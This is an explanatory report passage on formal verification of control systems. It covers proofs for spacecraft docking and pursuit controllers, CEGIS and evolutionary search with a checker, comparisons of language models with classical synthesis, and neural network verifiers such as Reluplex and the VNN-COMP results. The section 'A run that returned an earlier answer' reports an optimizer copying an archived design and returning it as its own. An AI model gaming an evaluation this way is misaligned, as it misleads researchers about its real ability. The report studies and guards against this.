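The comparison took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table rather than a verification, because ACAS X interpolates between grid points in flight and they had not checked the values in between. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions, and an intruder that flies in a straight line and never reacts. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) partly drops the assumption about the intruder by modelling the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently.

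The developers found a very similar case of bad do-not-climb advice by simulation, so that fault alone does not show that a proof was necessary. The proof added a standard to compare the table with. The regions hold for any pilot delay or acceleration put into the formulas, and for any later version of the table. Checking each of the 648 billion points against them takes a little arithmetic, instead of a simulation of the possible futures from that point.

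### When no certificate turns up

The half-distance argument proves that the straight-line docking law is safe from every start at rest, but a method that searches only for ellipses would reject it. A short calculation shows that no ellipse centred on the target can contain the start at 1.2 m, stay inside the speed limit and be invariant under this law. The set found by hand is a wedge with its point at the target. An ellipse around the same start also includes states in which the craft has overshot or is moving away, so the proof would have to cover those states.

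Jain and colleagues found no certificate for one linear-quadratic regulator, although it broke no limit on any sampled path. The regulator is fast, and its errors eventually shrink to about 42% of their size each second. Some similar laws with high gains did get a certificate of stability. The obstacle was proving safety, because no ellipsoid both contained the mission's starting states and fitted inside the speed limit. The regulator may have a real fault that the sampled paths missed, or it may be safe in a way that no ellipsoid can express. Other shapes would settle more cases, but they need more parameters and harder checks.

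### Thrusters that hold their command

Every docking and pursuit certificate in the main experiments relies on Euler's method, which ignores how thrust changes the position during each second. Jain and colleagues re-checked the 24 docking and pursuit designs they cite, using the held-thrust equations that had changed their pursuit ranking.

All 24 designs still had a certificate, with their gains and their function V unchanged. Of the twelve docking designs, eight needed at most three more steps, and the other four needed fewer than before.

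The six pursuit designs with the smallest certified radii lost their lead when their radii grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7, while the radii of the other six grew by a factor of 1.04 to 1.55. In a simulation with the search's own evader, those six former leaders let the target get 0.029 to 0.043 away, and the others kept it within 0.024.

The gains explain much of this. One of the leading designs has position and velocity gains of about 0.75 and 1.75. In a straight-line version of the problem, Euler's method predicts that errors under these gains eventually shrink to a quarter of their size each second. With held thrust, they shrink only to about 68%, and the craft overshoots from one second to the next. The search had found gains that suit Euler's method unusually well. The guarantees were correct for the model used, but the small radii came partly from that model's error.

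### Limited thrust and noisy measurements

The docking certificates assume that the thrusters can deliver any command. With a limit of 0.2 m/s² per axis, each of the two thrusters may be at its lower limit, within its range or at its upper limit, so the proof must treat nine cases separately. Eleven of the twelve cited docking designs still have a proof that V falls, with guaranteed docking times 1.0 to 2.2 times as long as without the limit. The procedure found no certificate for the twelfth.

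These proofs show that the craft still arrives when its thrusters are limited, but they do not extend the speed-limit guarantee to that case. For many designs the extension looks easy, because the original proof applies unchanged if the craft stays inside the certified ellipsoid and the controller never commands more acceleration than the thrusters can deliver. Across the twenty docking designs found with GPT-6 Astra, the largest command in the ellipsoid was 0.094 m/s², less than half the limit. However, Jain and colleagues report these peaks as measurements, not theorems, and the peak was above 0.2 m/s² for all twenty designs from one classical method.

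Measurement noise enters the equations as the evader's thrust does, as an unknown with a known maximum size. All 24 designs kept their certificates, provided the noise was small enough. For docking, the sensor error could be at most 0.5 to 1 mm in position and 0.5 to 1 mm/s in velocity, depending on the design. This requirement is demanding because the final tolerance is only 2 cm. At half the permitted noise, docking could take up to 2.1 times as many steps as it would without noise. The pursuit designs tolerated errors of about 3 mm.

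The same proofs allow for rounding in the flight computer, though they assume a standard limit on each rounding error instead of proving it. Even with single-precision arithmetic, rounding reduced the permitted noise by no more than 0.4%.

### The same controller on a different task

A certificate applies only to one model and one requirement. Jain and colleagues re-checked the docking designs, unchanged, on modified tasks to see how well they would transfer.

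| Change to the task | GPT-6 Astra designs still certified | Classical synthesis designs still certified |
|---|---|---|
| Geostationary orbit | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sideways thruster at half strength | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Tighter speed limit | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Starts a quarter farther out | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Some of the much slower designs from which the searches began could still pass under the tighter limit and from the more distant starts, so those tasks are not impossible. The champions failed because they had used up the original task's margin to dock faster. An engineer who reused one of them after a small change of requirement would have a valid proof, but only for the old requirement. Re-checking is so quick that there is no excuse for skipping it, but it only helps if somebody notices that the task has changed and updates the model.

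The first two rows also show that the certificates depend much more on the assumed thruster strength than on the assumed orbital motion, so for this manoeuvre a thruster test is far more useful than a better model of gravity. Moving to geostationary orbit slows the orbital motion by a factor of about fifteen, but it changed the median docking bound by at most one step, because orbital effects are tiny compared with thrust at a distance of one metre. Halving one thruster's strength invalidated nineteen of the twenty GPT-6 Astra certificates.

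### What the re-checks leave open

All the guarantees apply only at the moments of measurement, once a second, so the craft can break a rule in between. The hand-made proof has this weakness too. For example, under the straight-line law, a deputy 1 m away might be closing at 0.5 m/s, exactly half the distance. One second later, its closing speed is again half the distance. But half a second in, it is 0.775 m away and closing at 0.4 m/s, slightly more than half. The craft stays within the real speed limit only because that limit includes a 0.2 m/s margin. Without the margin, it would have broken the limit between two measurements that both satisfied it. Jain and colleagues list behaviour between samples among the things they have not covered.

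The theorems also do not establish how far from the target the linear equations of orbital motion remain accurate enough. The error is probably negligible at a metre, but the theorems place no limit on distance. The noise theorems do not cover a sensor whose constant bias exceeds the small permitted error.

Most of the re-checks changed one assumption at a time. A design may have separate proofs for noisy sensors, limited thrust and held commands, but no theorem combines all three, even though a real approach would involve them all at once.

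## Checking during the generator's search or only at the end

A checker can examine only the generator's final candidate, or it can examine every candidate during the search. Both methods prevent an unproved controller from flying, but they can differ greatly in how often the search produces a controller that the checker can prove safe.

### Filtering finished candidates

In the simplest arrangement, the generator finishes optimizing its own objective before the checker passes or rejects the result. The comparison of the finished ACAS X table with regions proved safe worked this way. Checking only at the end requires no access to the generator, so it also works on software from a supplier who won't say how they made it.

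Checking only at the end does not steer the search towards designs that the checker can verify. For example, no docking certificate was found for the linear-quadratic regulator. The generator has to try again after each rejection, so the amount of computation depends on how many tries it takes.

### How many attempts to expect

If each candidate passes with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of attempts needed to get a pass, m, is 1/p. For example, if one candidate in five passes, the generator needs five attempts on average. The first attempt always takes place, and if it fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, the generator needs another m attempts on average. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p.

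*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) analyses a language model that works through four stages: writing code, getting it to compile, finding loop invariants and satisfying a solver. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ and the model repeats the stage until it succeeds, it needs 4/δ attempts on average, or eight when δ is 0.5. The paper cites published success rates between 0.36 and 0.88 for tasks of this kind.

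The 90,000 trials used to test the formula drew their waiting times at random from the same distribution that the formula assumes. The close match therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that real language models behave this way. The paper's formula for setting time limits underestimates the chance of unusually long runs, even under its own assumptions. At δ = 0.5, it puts the chance of needing more than ten attempts below 1%, but the true figure is about 17%, the probability of fewer than four heads in ten tosses of a fair coin.

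The average is little help when p is close to zero. If one candidate in a million passes and a language model takes ten seconds over each, the average wait is 116 days. If no candidate can pass, the search never ends, and a long run of failures is not enough to tell the two cases apart. Jain and colleagues gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b eleven statements to prove in Lean, all of which a fixed template can prove. It proved none of them in 88 calls, even though it received the Lean compiler's errors after each failure.

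Attempts at the same task also tend to fail together. Suppose a model passes 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 0.1% of the time on the rest. It needs an average of about 500 attempts per task to get a pass, because the hard tasks take about 1,000 each. An estimate based on its overall pass rate of 45% would be just over two. Repetition within a single answer has a similar effect. In one attitude-control experiment, Jain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for twelve controllers per call and got near-copies, which are worth little more than one attempt.

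### Returning counterexamples

When a candidate breaks a rule, the checker can send the generator the case that broke it. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) works this way. The generator proposes a candidate, the checker either proves that it satisfies the rule or returns a counterexample, and the generator's next candidate must handle every counterexample found so far.

In one example, the second gain of the straight-line docking law is fixed at 0.8. The generator has to find the largest first gain, in steps of 0.1 up to 0.9, that keeps the speed within the limit from every start at rest within 3 m.

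1. With no counterexamples to go on, the generator proposes 0.9. The checker returns the start at 1.2 m, from which the craft is too fast after one second.
2. The generator replays that start with smaller gains. Those from 0.8 down to 0.4 all break the limit, so it proposes 0.3. The checker returns the start at 3 m, from which the craft is closing at 0.68 m/s after three seconds, where the limit is 0.61 m/s.
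3. The generator proposes 0.2, which passes both replays, and the checker proves it safe by the half-distance argument.

The checker ran only three times because the start at 1.2 m ruled out five gains without it. Replaying a path usually takes much less computation than attempting a proof.

The method is older than language models. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) cites work from 2015 that used counterexamples to construct Lyapunov functions for systems that switch between modes. The generator can also be a learning algorithm, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025), where reinforcement learning proposes a battery controller and counterexamples are used to retrain it. That paper's verifier works from sampled behaviour, so the loop ends when the requirement holds with a chosen probability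 and confidence, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof.

A language model can also be the generator. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes such loops and lists SMT solvers, static analysers, compilers and test suites as possible verifiers. If the verifier is a test suite, a pass gives no more assurance than ordinary testing does.

The benefit of feedback seems to depend on the task. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports that counterexamples, especially in clusters, substantially improved language models' ability to infer regular expressions (patterns for matching text). Jain and colleagues compared docking searches in which the model saw the latest designs and scores with searches in which it saw only the initial ones. GPT-6 Astra reached a median docking bound of 38 steps either way. On the pursuit task,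 feedback helped GPT-5.6 Sol in 12 of 20 paired runs and hurt in 6, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. These prompts contained scores and certification results but no counterexample paths, so they are a weak test of CEGIS.

A failed search for a certificate produces only the condition that failed, for example that the safe region does not contain the starting states, and not such a path. A generator that treats every such failure as a real violation will avoid some safe controllers.

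### Keeping certified designs as parents

An evolutionary search can use the checker without counterexamples. The search makes each generation of designs by randomly changing selected parents, and the checker's results can influence which designs become parents.

In *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, Verdier and Mazo (2020) evolved controllers together with functions much like Lyapunov functions, and used an SMT solver to prove them correct. Genetic programming evolves whole formulas. The program can store each one as a tree of variables and operations, and a grammar ensures that every altered tree is still a valid controller (*Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems*, 2020).

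Jain and colleagues keep the formula fixed and evolve only its numbers. Their docking search runs for 24 generations of 28 designs, with six parents in each generation. Mutation either perturbs the gains and the certificate together, or perturbs the gains and computes a new certificate from them. The mutation steps shrink by 12% per generation.

To test whether certified parents matter, the researchers ran two versions of the search from the same 20 starting populations. One version reserved half the parent places for certified designs, while the other gave every place to the lowest-cost designs. Both produced new designs only by random mutation and ranked designs by the same simulated cost, which combines thrust, speed-limit violations, docking time and final miss.

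| | Certified parents kept | Cheapest parents only |
|---|---|---|
| New designs | 10,120 | 10,120 |
| Passed a quick stability screen | 7,002 | 9,399 |
| Certified | 515 | 0 |

Of the 560 designs in the starting populations, 144 were certified. Without the rule, none of these remained after the first generation. The certified designs did not score best on the search's objective, so the search dropped them and never found any more. Judged by the stability screen alone, the search without the rule would have looked more successful than the search with it.

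The controllers found without the rule might still have been provable, because each design carries its own certificate and nothing in that search kept those certificates valid. Jain and colleagues therefore looked for new certificates for the 9,399 controllers that had passed the screen. They tried eight variants of a textbook formula and then convex optimization at twenty contraction rates, which took 3.7 hours of computing. They found certificates for two controllers, with docking bounds of 88 and 223 steps. The same procedures did certify controllers from the starting populations, so the search had probably moved towards controllers that are harder to certify.

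This is good evidence for checking during the search, but it comes from one problem, one family of certificates and the procedures that the researchers tried. All 20 runs used the same docking task. Certificates of another shape, such as the wedge that proves the straight-line law safe, might certify more controllers. Filtering at the end might work better on pursuit, where random mutation improved the certified result much more readily than on docking, but the researchers did not run the comparison there.

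Keeping certified parents does not by itself give good designs. With this rule, the search ended at a median docking bound of 344 steps when it ranked candidates by simulated cost, and 152 steps when it ranked them by the certified bound itself.

A pass-or-fail check can also leave a search without guidance. On the docking problem, CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary method that adapts the size and direction of its steps, started with steps so large that nearly every design failed. The check gave every failure the same result, and the search typically stopped after 56 of its 534 permitted proposals. Restarts and much smaller initial steps reduced its median bound from 182 to 121.

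Running the exact check on every design during the search is practical for docking because the check is quick. For attitude control, the search used a floating-point check and left the exact one until the end. All 158 final designs in that comparison passed the exact check with their scores unchanged, and the gate would have stopped any that failed.

### Building the proof into the design

A correct-by-construction method includes safety as a constraint in the calculation that produces the controller, so in principle it never generates an unsafe design.

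One kind of synthesis tool divides the possible states into a grid of cells. For each cell and command, it works out every cell that the vehicle could reach next. It deletes the cells that break the safety rule, then keeps deleting cells from which every command might lead to a deleted cell, until there are no more to delete. The remaining cells and their safe commands form the controller. *Formal Synthesis of Analytic Controllers for Sampled-Data Systems via Genetic Programming* (2018) cites several tools of this kind, including PESSOA and SCOTS. The main obstacle is the number of cells. With 100 intervals per variable, the four-variable docking problem has 100 million cells, and a six-variable version has a trillion.

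Convex optimization avoids the grid. The condition that V must shrink multiplies the unknown gains K by the unknown certificate P, which makes the problem hard to solve. For pursuit at a fixed contraction rate, an engineer can instead solve for Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ, because the conditions are linear in these unknowns. Any solution then gives both the gains, K = YQ⁻¹, and their certificate, P = Q⁻¹.

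This change of variables does not work with the docking speed limit. For that case, Jain and colleagues used the classical method, which alternates between improving the certificate with the gains fixed and improving the gains with the certificate fixed. It can stop at a design that is better than similar designs but not the best overall. With one thruster at half strength, it produced no certified design of its own in two of ten runs, although the starting populations contained certified designs.

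The construction also relies on software that may round a number the wrong way. Jain and colleagues checked these designs with the exact checker they used for all the others. Their improved version requires slightly more contraction from the solver than necessary, so that the result still passes after rounding.

### Language models against classical methods

Jain and colleagues compared four language models with classical methods on docking, pursuit and attitude control. Each method ran 20 times per problem and was allowed the same number of proposals. The models wrote roughly one in eight proposals on docking and pursuit and one in five on attitude control, and random mutation produced the rest. The table gives the median results.

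| Method | Docking bound, steps (lower is better) | Pursuit radius (lower is better) | Attitude region, degrees (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 0.02960 | 98.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 | 0.02857 | 105.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 | 0.02986 | 102.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 0.04009 | 99.9 |
| Best standard classical method | 52 | 0.03388 | 105.2 |
| Classical certificate optimizer | 40 | 0.02862 | not run |
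| Law tuned by hand | none | none | 126.9 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed the standard methods in every run on docking and pursuit. But those methods chose their certificates by textbook rules, while the models chose gains and certificate together to optimize the quantity being scored. A classical optimizer that also shapes the certificate for the score, added after the main comparison, eliminated most of the models' lead. On docking, there was no detectable difference between this optimizer and either model. On pursuit, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and came within 0.2% of GPT-6 Astra, and a finer search with a textbook method matched Astra's radius. The optimizer's median solver time was 3 minutes per run on docking and 8 on pursuit.

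The models' ranking partly reflects their settings. All four ran at low reasoning effort, but at that setting GPT-5.6 Sol produced a median of 5,824 output tokens per docking call and Claude Opus 5.5 only 1,086. In a separate test, raising the reasoning effort and the output limit reduced Claude Fable 5.1's median from 49.5 steps to 39 but made no detectable difference for gpt-oss-120b.

In all but one run, GPT-6 Astra's first batch of proposals came within a few steps of its final docking bound. The model may have reached these designs by reasoning or by recalling similar ones from its training data. When the prompt described a thruster at half strength, all four runs that finished before a spending cap stopped the test ended with certified designs, at a median of 38 steps. This shows that the model can adapt to a stated change, but not whether it does so by reasoning or recall.

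Attitude control is the only nonlinear problem of the three, and no model detectably beat CMA-ES on it in the mixed search. When the models wrote every proposal, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a median of 115.7° and beat CMA-ES in 19 of 20 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 93.7° and lost all 20. The searches started from deliberately weak designs, and every median stayed below the result of the control law an engineer had tuned by hand. Claude's result is worth following up, but a win by one model over one optimizer on one nonlinear task does not establish a general advantage for language models over classical design.

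### What a search does with gaps in the specification

A search optimized against a gate will exploit anything the specification leaves unconstrained. For instance, the pursuit designs with the smallest certified radii relied on high thrust, which the problem did not limit.

The best attitude result shows the same effect, with the search trading speed for a larger certified region almost as far as the rules allowed. The design came from a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote every proposal, and its certified region was 128.2°, slightly larger than that of the hand-tuned law. The rules required V to shrink to at most 0.995 of its value at each 0.1-second step, and this design's figure was 0.99487. At that rate V is certain to halve within about 13.5 seconds, compared with 11 for the hand-tuned law.

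Jain and colleagues scored attitude designs by the angle rather than by the largest value of V in the certified region, which closed a loophole in advance. Multiplying the gains by a constant would have raised the largest value of V without making the region any larger.

A poor choice of score is harder to notice when all the designs pass the check. In another set of docking experiments, models optimized an approximate version of the docking bound. Two designs tied at 8,594, but the researchers found that their actual bounds were 59 and 2,896 steps. The gate had worked, since both designs were certified, but an engineer who trusted the approximate score could still have flown the one with the 2,896-step bound.

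People therefore have to settle the target before the search begins and keep the generator from changing it. *AutoCedar* (2026) does this for access-control policies, the rules for who may use what in a computer system. The language model searches for a policy that meets a reviewed target, and a verifier checks its attempts. This review cannot catch every gap in the target, so it also makes sense to look at what the successful designs have in common, such as unusually high thrust, and ask whether the requirement should have allowed it.

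### A run that returned an earlier answer

The search environment can have gaps too. In an early pilot run on docking, the optimizer read an archived answer and returned that design as its own proposal, with all 24 numbers matching. After Jain and colleagues hid the earlier results, the same run produced a score 2.6 times worse. They excluded the copied result and isolated later runs from earlier answers.

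The checker remained sound and the copied design had a valid certificate, but counting that design would have greatly overstated the model's ability to design controllers. Comparing submissions with old answers catches exact copies but can miss partial ones, so the researchers also kept the evaluator and its count of proposals where the model could not access them.

A permitted tool can make a comparison less equal than it looks. One version of GPT-6 Astra was allowed to run code, and it ran Python in 58 of 161 sessions, including calls to a standard optimizer. None of this counted against its allowance of proposals, but it made no detectable difference to the docking results.

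### A statistical audit instead of a proof

In *Agentic AutoResearch*, Jain and Linares also check a language model's output, but they use statistics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adjusted the training settings of neural networks that learn to imitate an optimal-control solver. The two tasks were a rendezvous and a docking approach around a 5 m sphere that the craft must not enter.

Training twice with identical settings can produce different networks, because training involves random choices that depend on a number called the seed. The audit first trains networks with the default settings and ten seeds to measure how much the score varies by chance. It then trains networks with the best settings and ten new seeds. It accepts those settings only if the average score improves by at least two standard deviations of that chance variation and every network meets the safety conditions in simulation. Finally,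 it undoes each change in turn to see which ones mattered.

On the rendezvous, the average final miss fell from 4.04 m to 0.101 m, an improvement of 15.0 standard deviations. On docking, the score fell from 8.45 to 0.38, an improvement of 5.2 standard deviations. The audit also changed the researchers' choice of docking network. The best single run had scored 0.33, but its settings averaged 0.61 with fresh seeds, so the researchers chose settings that gave 0.38 more consistently.

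A margin of 5.2 standard deviations is strong evidence that the new settings train better networks on average, but it doesn't measure how likely a network is to avoid the sphere. Each docking network stayed outside the sphere from 128 test starting points. If those were a random sample of real starting points, the 3/n rule would still allow violations in up to 2.3% of approaches. The networks also relied on a filter that corrects commands near the sphere, which Jain and Linares call "a soft assurance, not a guarantee".

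A docking certificate covers a whole region of starting states, but only for one fixed controller. Retraining a network with a new seed produces a different controller, which would need its own proof. A proof about one controller therefore cannot replace the audit, which was designed to evaluate settings across such retrainings. Jain and colleagues use proofs for individual designs and statistics to compare the methods that found them. In the AutoResearch audit, each task had only one run of the language model, so nobody knows how often another run would find settings as good.

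## Proofs and in-flight monitors for neural network controllers

Jain and Linares could only audit their networks statistically, because a neural network is much harder to prove safe than an explicit control law. The docking law is a single linear formula, so one algebraic argument about squares covers every state. A network in effect uses a different formula in each part of the state space, and even a small network can divide that space into more parts than anyone could list.

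Engineers can still prove some properties of networks before flight with purpose-built software. Without a proof, they can fly the network under a monitor that hands control to a simpler, proved controller when necessary.

### Two cases for every unit

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The most common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is therefore either on or off, and its output is a linear function in both cases. Once a verifier assumes that each unit is on or off, the whole network becomes one linear function.

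Suppose a tiny network reads the distance d to the docking target, between 0 and 1.5 m, and outputs the closing speed v that the craft should aim for. It has two units, p and q:

p = max(0, d − 0.4)

q = max(0, d − 1)

v = 0.1 + 0.8p − 0.6q

The speed v must never exceed the limit of 0.2 + 0.5d, where d is the distance. A solver searches for a distance at which v exceeds this limit, checking one combination of cases at a time.

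| p | q | Distances | v | Smallest gap below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 0.4 m | 0.1 | 0.10 m/s |
| on | off | 0.4 to 1 m | 0.8d − 0.22 | 0.12 m/s |
| on | on | 1 to 1.5 m | 0.2d + 0.38 | 0.12 m/s |
| off | on | none | | |

No combination contains a violation, so the requirement holds at every distance in the range. If the multiplier 0.8 were 1.1, the solver would find a violation in the second row. At 1 m, the network would command 0.76 m/s, which exceeds the limit of 0.7 m/s at that distance.

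The number of combinations doubles with each added unit, from four for two units to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Practical verifiers try to settle most units without splitting them into cases.

They do this with bounds. Over the range from 0 to 1.5 m, p never rises above the straight line 0.733d. The other unit, q, is never below zero and never below d − 1, so it is also never below a blend of the two, such as 0.15(d − 1). Substituting these lines gives

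v ≤ 0.1 + 0.8(0.733d) − 0.6 × 0.15(d − 1) ≈ 0.19 + 0.497d,

which is below the limit at every distance. This proves the requirement without considering any cases. The choice of 0.15 matters, because the simpler bound q ≥ 0 gives v ≤ 0.1 + 0.587d, which is above the limit beyond about 1.15 m and so proves nothing there. Leading verifiers tune thousands of such slopes automatically. If the bound is still too loose, they split one unit into its two cases, compute tighter lines for each and repeat, a procedure called branch and bound.

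### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of advice took up more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics, so researchers trained 45 networks that take up less than 3 MB to replace it. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and the outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

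Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, first ignores the rule that links each unit's sum to its output. It finds values that satisfy all the linear equations, then repairs the units whose values break that rule. It splits a unit into cases only after five repairs. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine which case applied to each of the others. Reluplex solved all eight simple queries in a test with a four-hour limit, and the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

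The main experiment checked ten properties. One was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved two versions of this property, each for 42 networks, in an average of 5 to 11 minutes per network. Proving a property about distant, slow aircraft took far longer, about 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four more. Another property, checked on a single network, took 50 hours, and one was never settled.

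Some properties did not hold. In one network, Reluplex found an input for which the advice differed from the original table. Simulations had also shown this fault, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, and the property did not account for this.

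### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers compare neural network verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven entered the following year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on three sets of control problems and one set of difficult image classifiers.

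| Networks | Queries | Proved by the best tool | Violations found | Unsettled | Tools that settled all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 3 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Image classifiers chosen for difficulty | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 0 |

The three best tools settled each of the ACAS Xu queries within 116 seconds. These queries are the ten properties from 2017, including the ones on which Reluplex had run out of time. Graphics processors account for part of the speed-up, but the benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading tools. Current tools can handle networks with a few hundred units and a handful of inputs, but often cannot handle image networks with thousands of inputs.

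Researchers can sometimes avoid the image problem by attaching a second network that generates the camera image from a few numbers. One benchmark does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the scene, and nine tools settled all 60 queries about it. But the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, and a real camera may capture others.

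A verifier checks what a generator produces, so its mistakes matter more than the generator's. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, which included reporting a violation without a counterexample. An early prototype gave 955 such answers, the fourth-placed tool 94 and the winner one. The organisers can easily detect a false report of a violation by running the network on the supplied input, but they usually detect a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a real counterexample.

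This is particularly relevant to Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, which its developers created in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, compared with the winner's 3,164, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. A machine can evidently generate a competitive verification tool, but a clean record in one competition is only evidence from testing. A better remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to make every tool output a proof along with its verdict. The safety of a gate would then depend on the correctness of only a small proof checker, rather than the whole tool.

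### Real numbers and rounded ones

A proof about a network usually treats its weights and sums as real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds after each operation. The rounded result can depend on the order of the additions. In single-precision arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network may add in different orders, so a network that satisfies its requirement in exact arithmetic can violate it slightly when it runs on the flight computer.

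The competition has the same difficulty with counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues chose one version of one program as the reference for running networks, which makes the verdicts reproducible, but they acknowledge that a borderline case could get a different verdict in another setup. A counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ earns its tool full points but does not refute another tool's proof.

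Rounding can affect whether a network obeys a limit only when its output is close to that limit. The two-unit network always stays at least 0.1 m/s below the speed limit, and rounding errors in such a short calculation are far smaller than that. For a larger network, an engineer can prove a slightly stricter limit and show separately that the accumulated rounding error is smaller than the difference. Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic can also cause errors. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps. Katz and colleagues write that this increases confidence in the results without guaranteeing soundness.

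### A safe network in an unsafe flight

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single piece of advice. None of them implies that two aircraft will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how the aircraft move and what the network advises next. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had verified for ACAS X.

The two-unit network has the same limitation. At 1 m it commands a closing speed of 0.58 m/s, which satisfies the requirement. But a craft already closing at 0.9 m/s is still breaking the 0.7 m/s limit, and the proof about the network does not rule that out.

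To prove something about how the vehicle will fly, a verifier has to connect the network to the vehicle model. The network's output goes into the model, the model's next state goes back into the network, and each further step adds another copy of both. Over 12 steps, a network with 40 units becomes a problem with 480 network units.

The verifier must also be able to handle the vehicle model, which can mean replacing the model with another network. In the quadrotor benchmark, the developers trained a small network to imitate the vehicle's equations of motion. The 68 proofs therefore apply to that network, and extending them to the quadrotor would require a separate bound on the difference between the two.

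### Proving that a learned controller docks

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), Mandal, Amir and colleagues tried several such methods on a two-dimensional docking task with a 12 kg deputy spacecraft. The speed limit was 0.2 m/s at the target and rose by about 0.002 m/s for each metre of distance from it. They wanted to prove that a controller trained with reinforcement learning keeps to this limit and eventually reaches a 0.7 m square around the target.

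The researchers first tried to verify an existing controller with two layers of 256 units. Verification was slow and often failed because the controller behaved badly. From one starting point less than a metre from the target, it moved steadily away before turning round. They then redesigned the training to suit the verifier. The new network had fewer inputs and two layers of 20 ReLUs. Its reward was for reducing the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances to the target, which is easier to reason about than the straight-line distance. Training runs started within 5 m of the target instead of within 150 m.

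They used k-induction for the new network, which examines k consecutive steps from an arbitrary state. The property was that after some number of steps k, either the distance sum or the corresponding sum of speeds has fallen by at least a fixed amount. The speed sum cannot fall forever because it cannot drop below zero, so if the property holds from every state, the craft must eventually move closer to the target.

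The verifier, Marabou, proved the property for positions up to 25 m from the target along each axis and speeds up to 0.2 m/s along each axis. Mandal and colleagues divided these states into 71 regions. The number of steps needed ranged from 1 to 12 and averaged 5. Half the regions took less than two seconds to verify, and the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the target were the hardest.

The proof establishes that the craft must eventually move closer, but not that it ever docks, because it could then drift away again. Mandal and colleagues formulated the missing property and left its proof to future work. The argument also assumes that the craft never leaves the range of positions and speeds that Marabou checked.

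Three other attempts failed:

- **Polar coordinates.** These make distance a single variable, and a network trained in them flew well in simulation. But the equations of motion became too nonlinear for the verifier.
- **Sets of reachable states.** The researchers tried to compute a sequence of sets containing everywhere the craft could be, ending inside the docking square. They could not find one.
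- **A grid of cells.** They divided the states into cells and worked out which cells the craft could reach from each. Every cell had a path that left the region altogether, even when they made the cells smaller. Many such paths are spurious. The craft may be able to go from cell A to one corner of cell B, and from another corner of B to cell C, without ever being able to go from A to C.

Certificates worked better. The researchers trained a second network alongside the controller to act as the certificate. Like a Lyapunov function, it gives every state a number V. V must be low in every permitted starting state and high in every unsafe state, and it must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the craft docks. If these conditions hold, the craft can never reach an unsafe state, because V starts low and only falls. The craft must also eventually dock, because V has a minimum and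 cannot keep falling. Marabou checks the conditions, and the researchers add any counterexamples it finds to the training data for the next round.

This method needs only one step of the vehicle model at a time, unlike k-induction over many steps. Mandal and colleagues report that it proved that the vehicle in the docking task stays within the speed limit and arrives, and they call this their most complete result. It is good evidence that engineers can prove a small learned controller safe if they train it with the proof in mind, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same for an arbitrary finished network, since the same group could not prove the original controller safe.

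### Checking the certificate in flight

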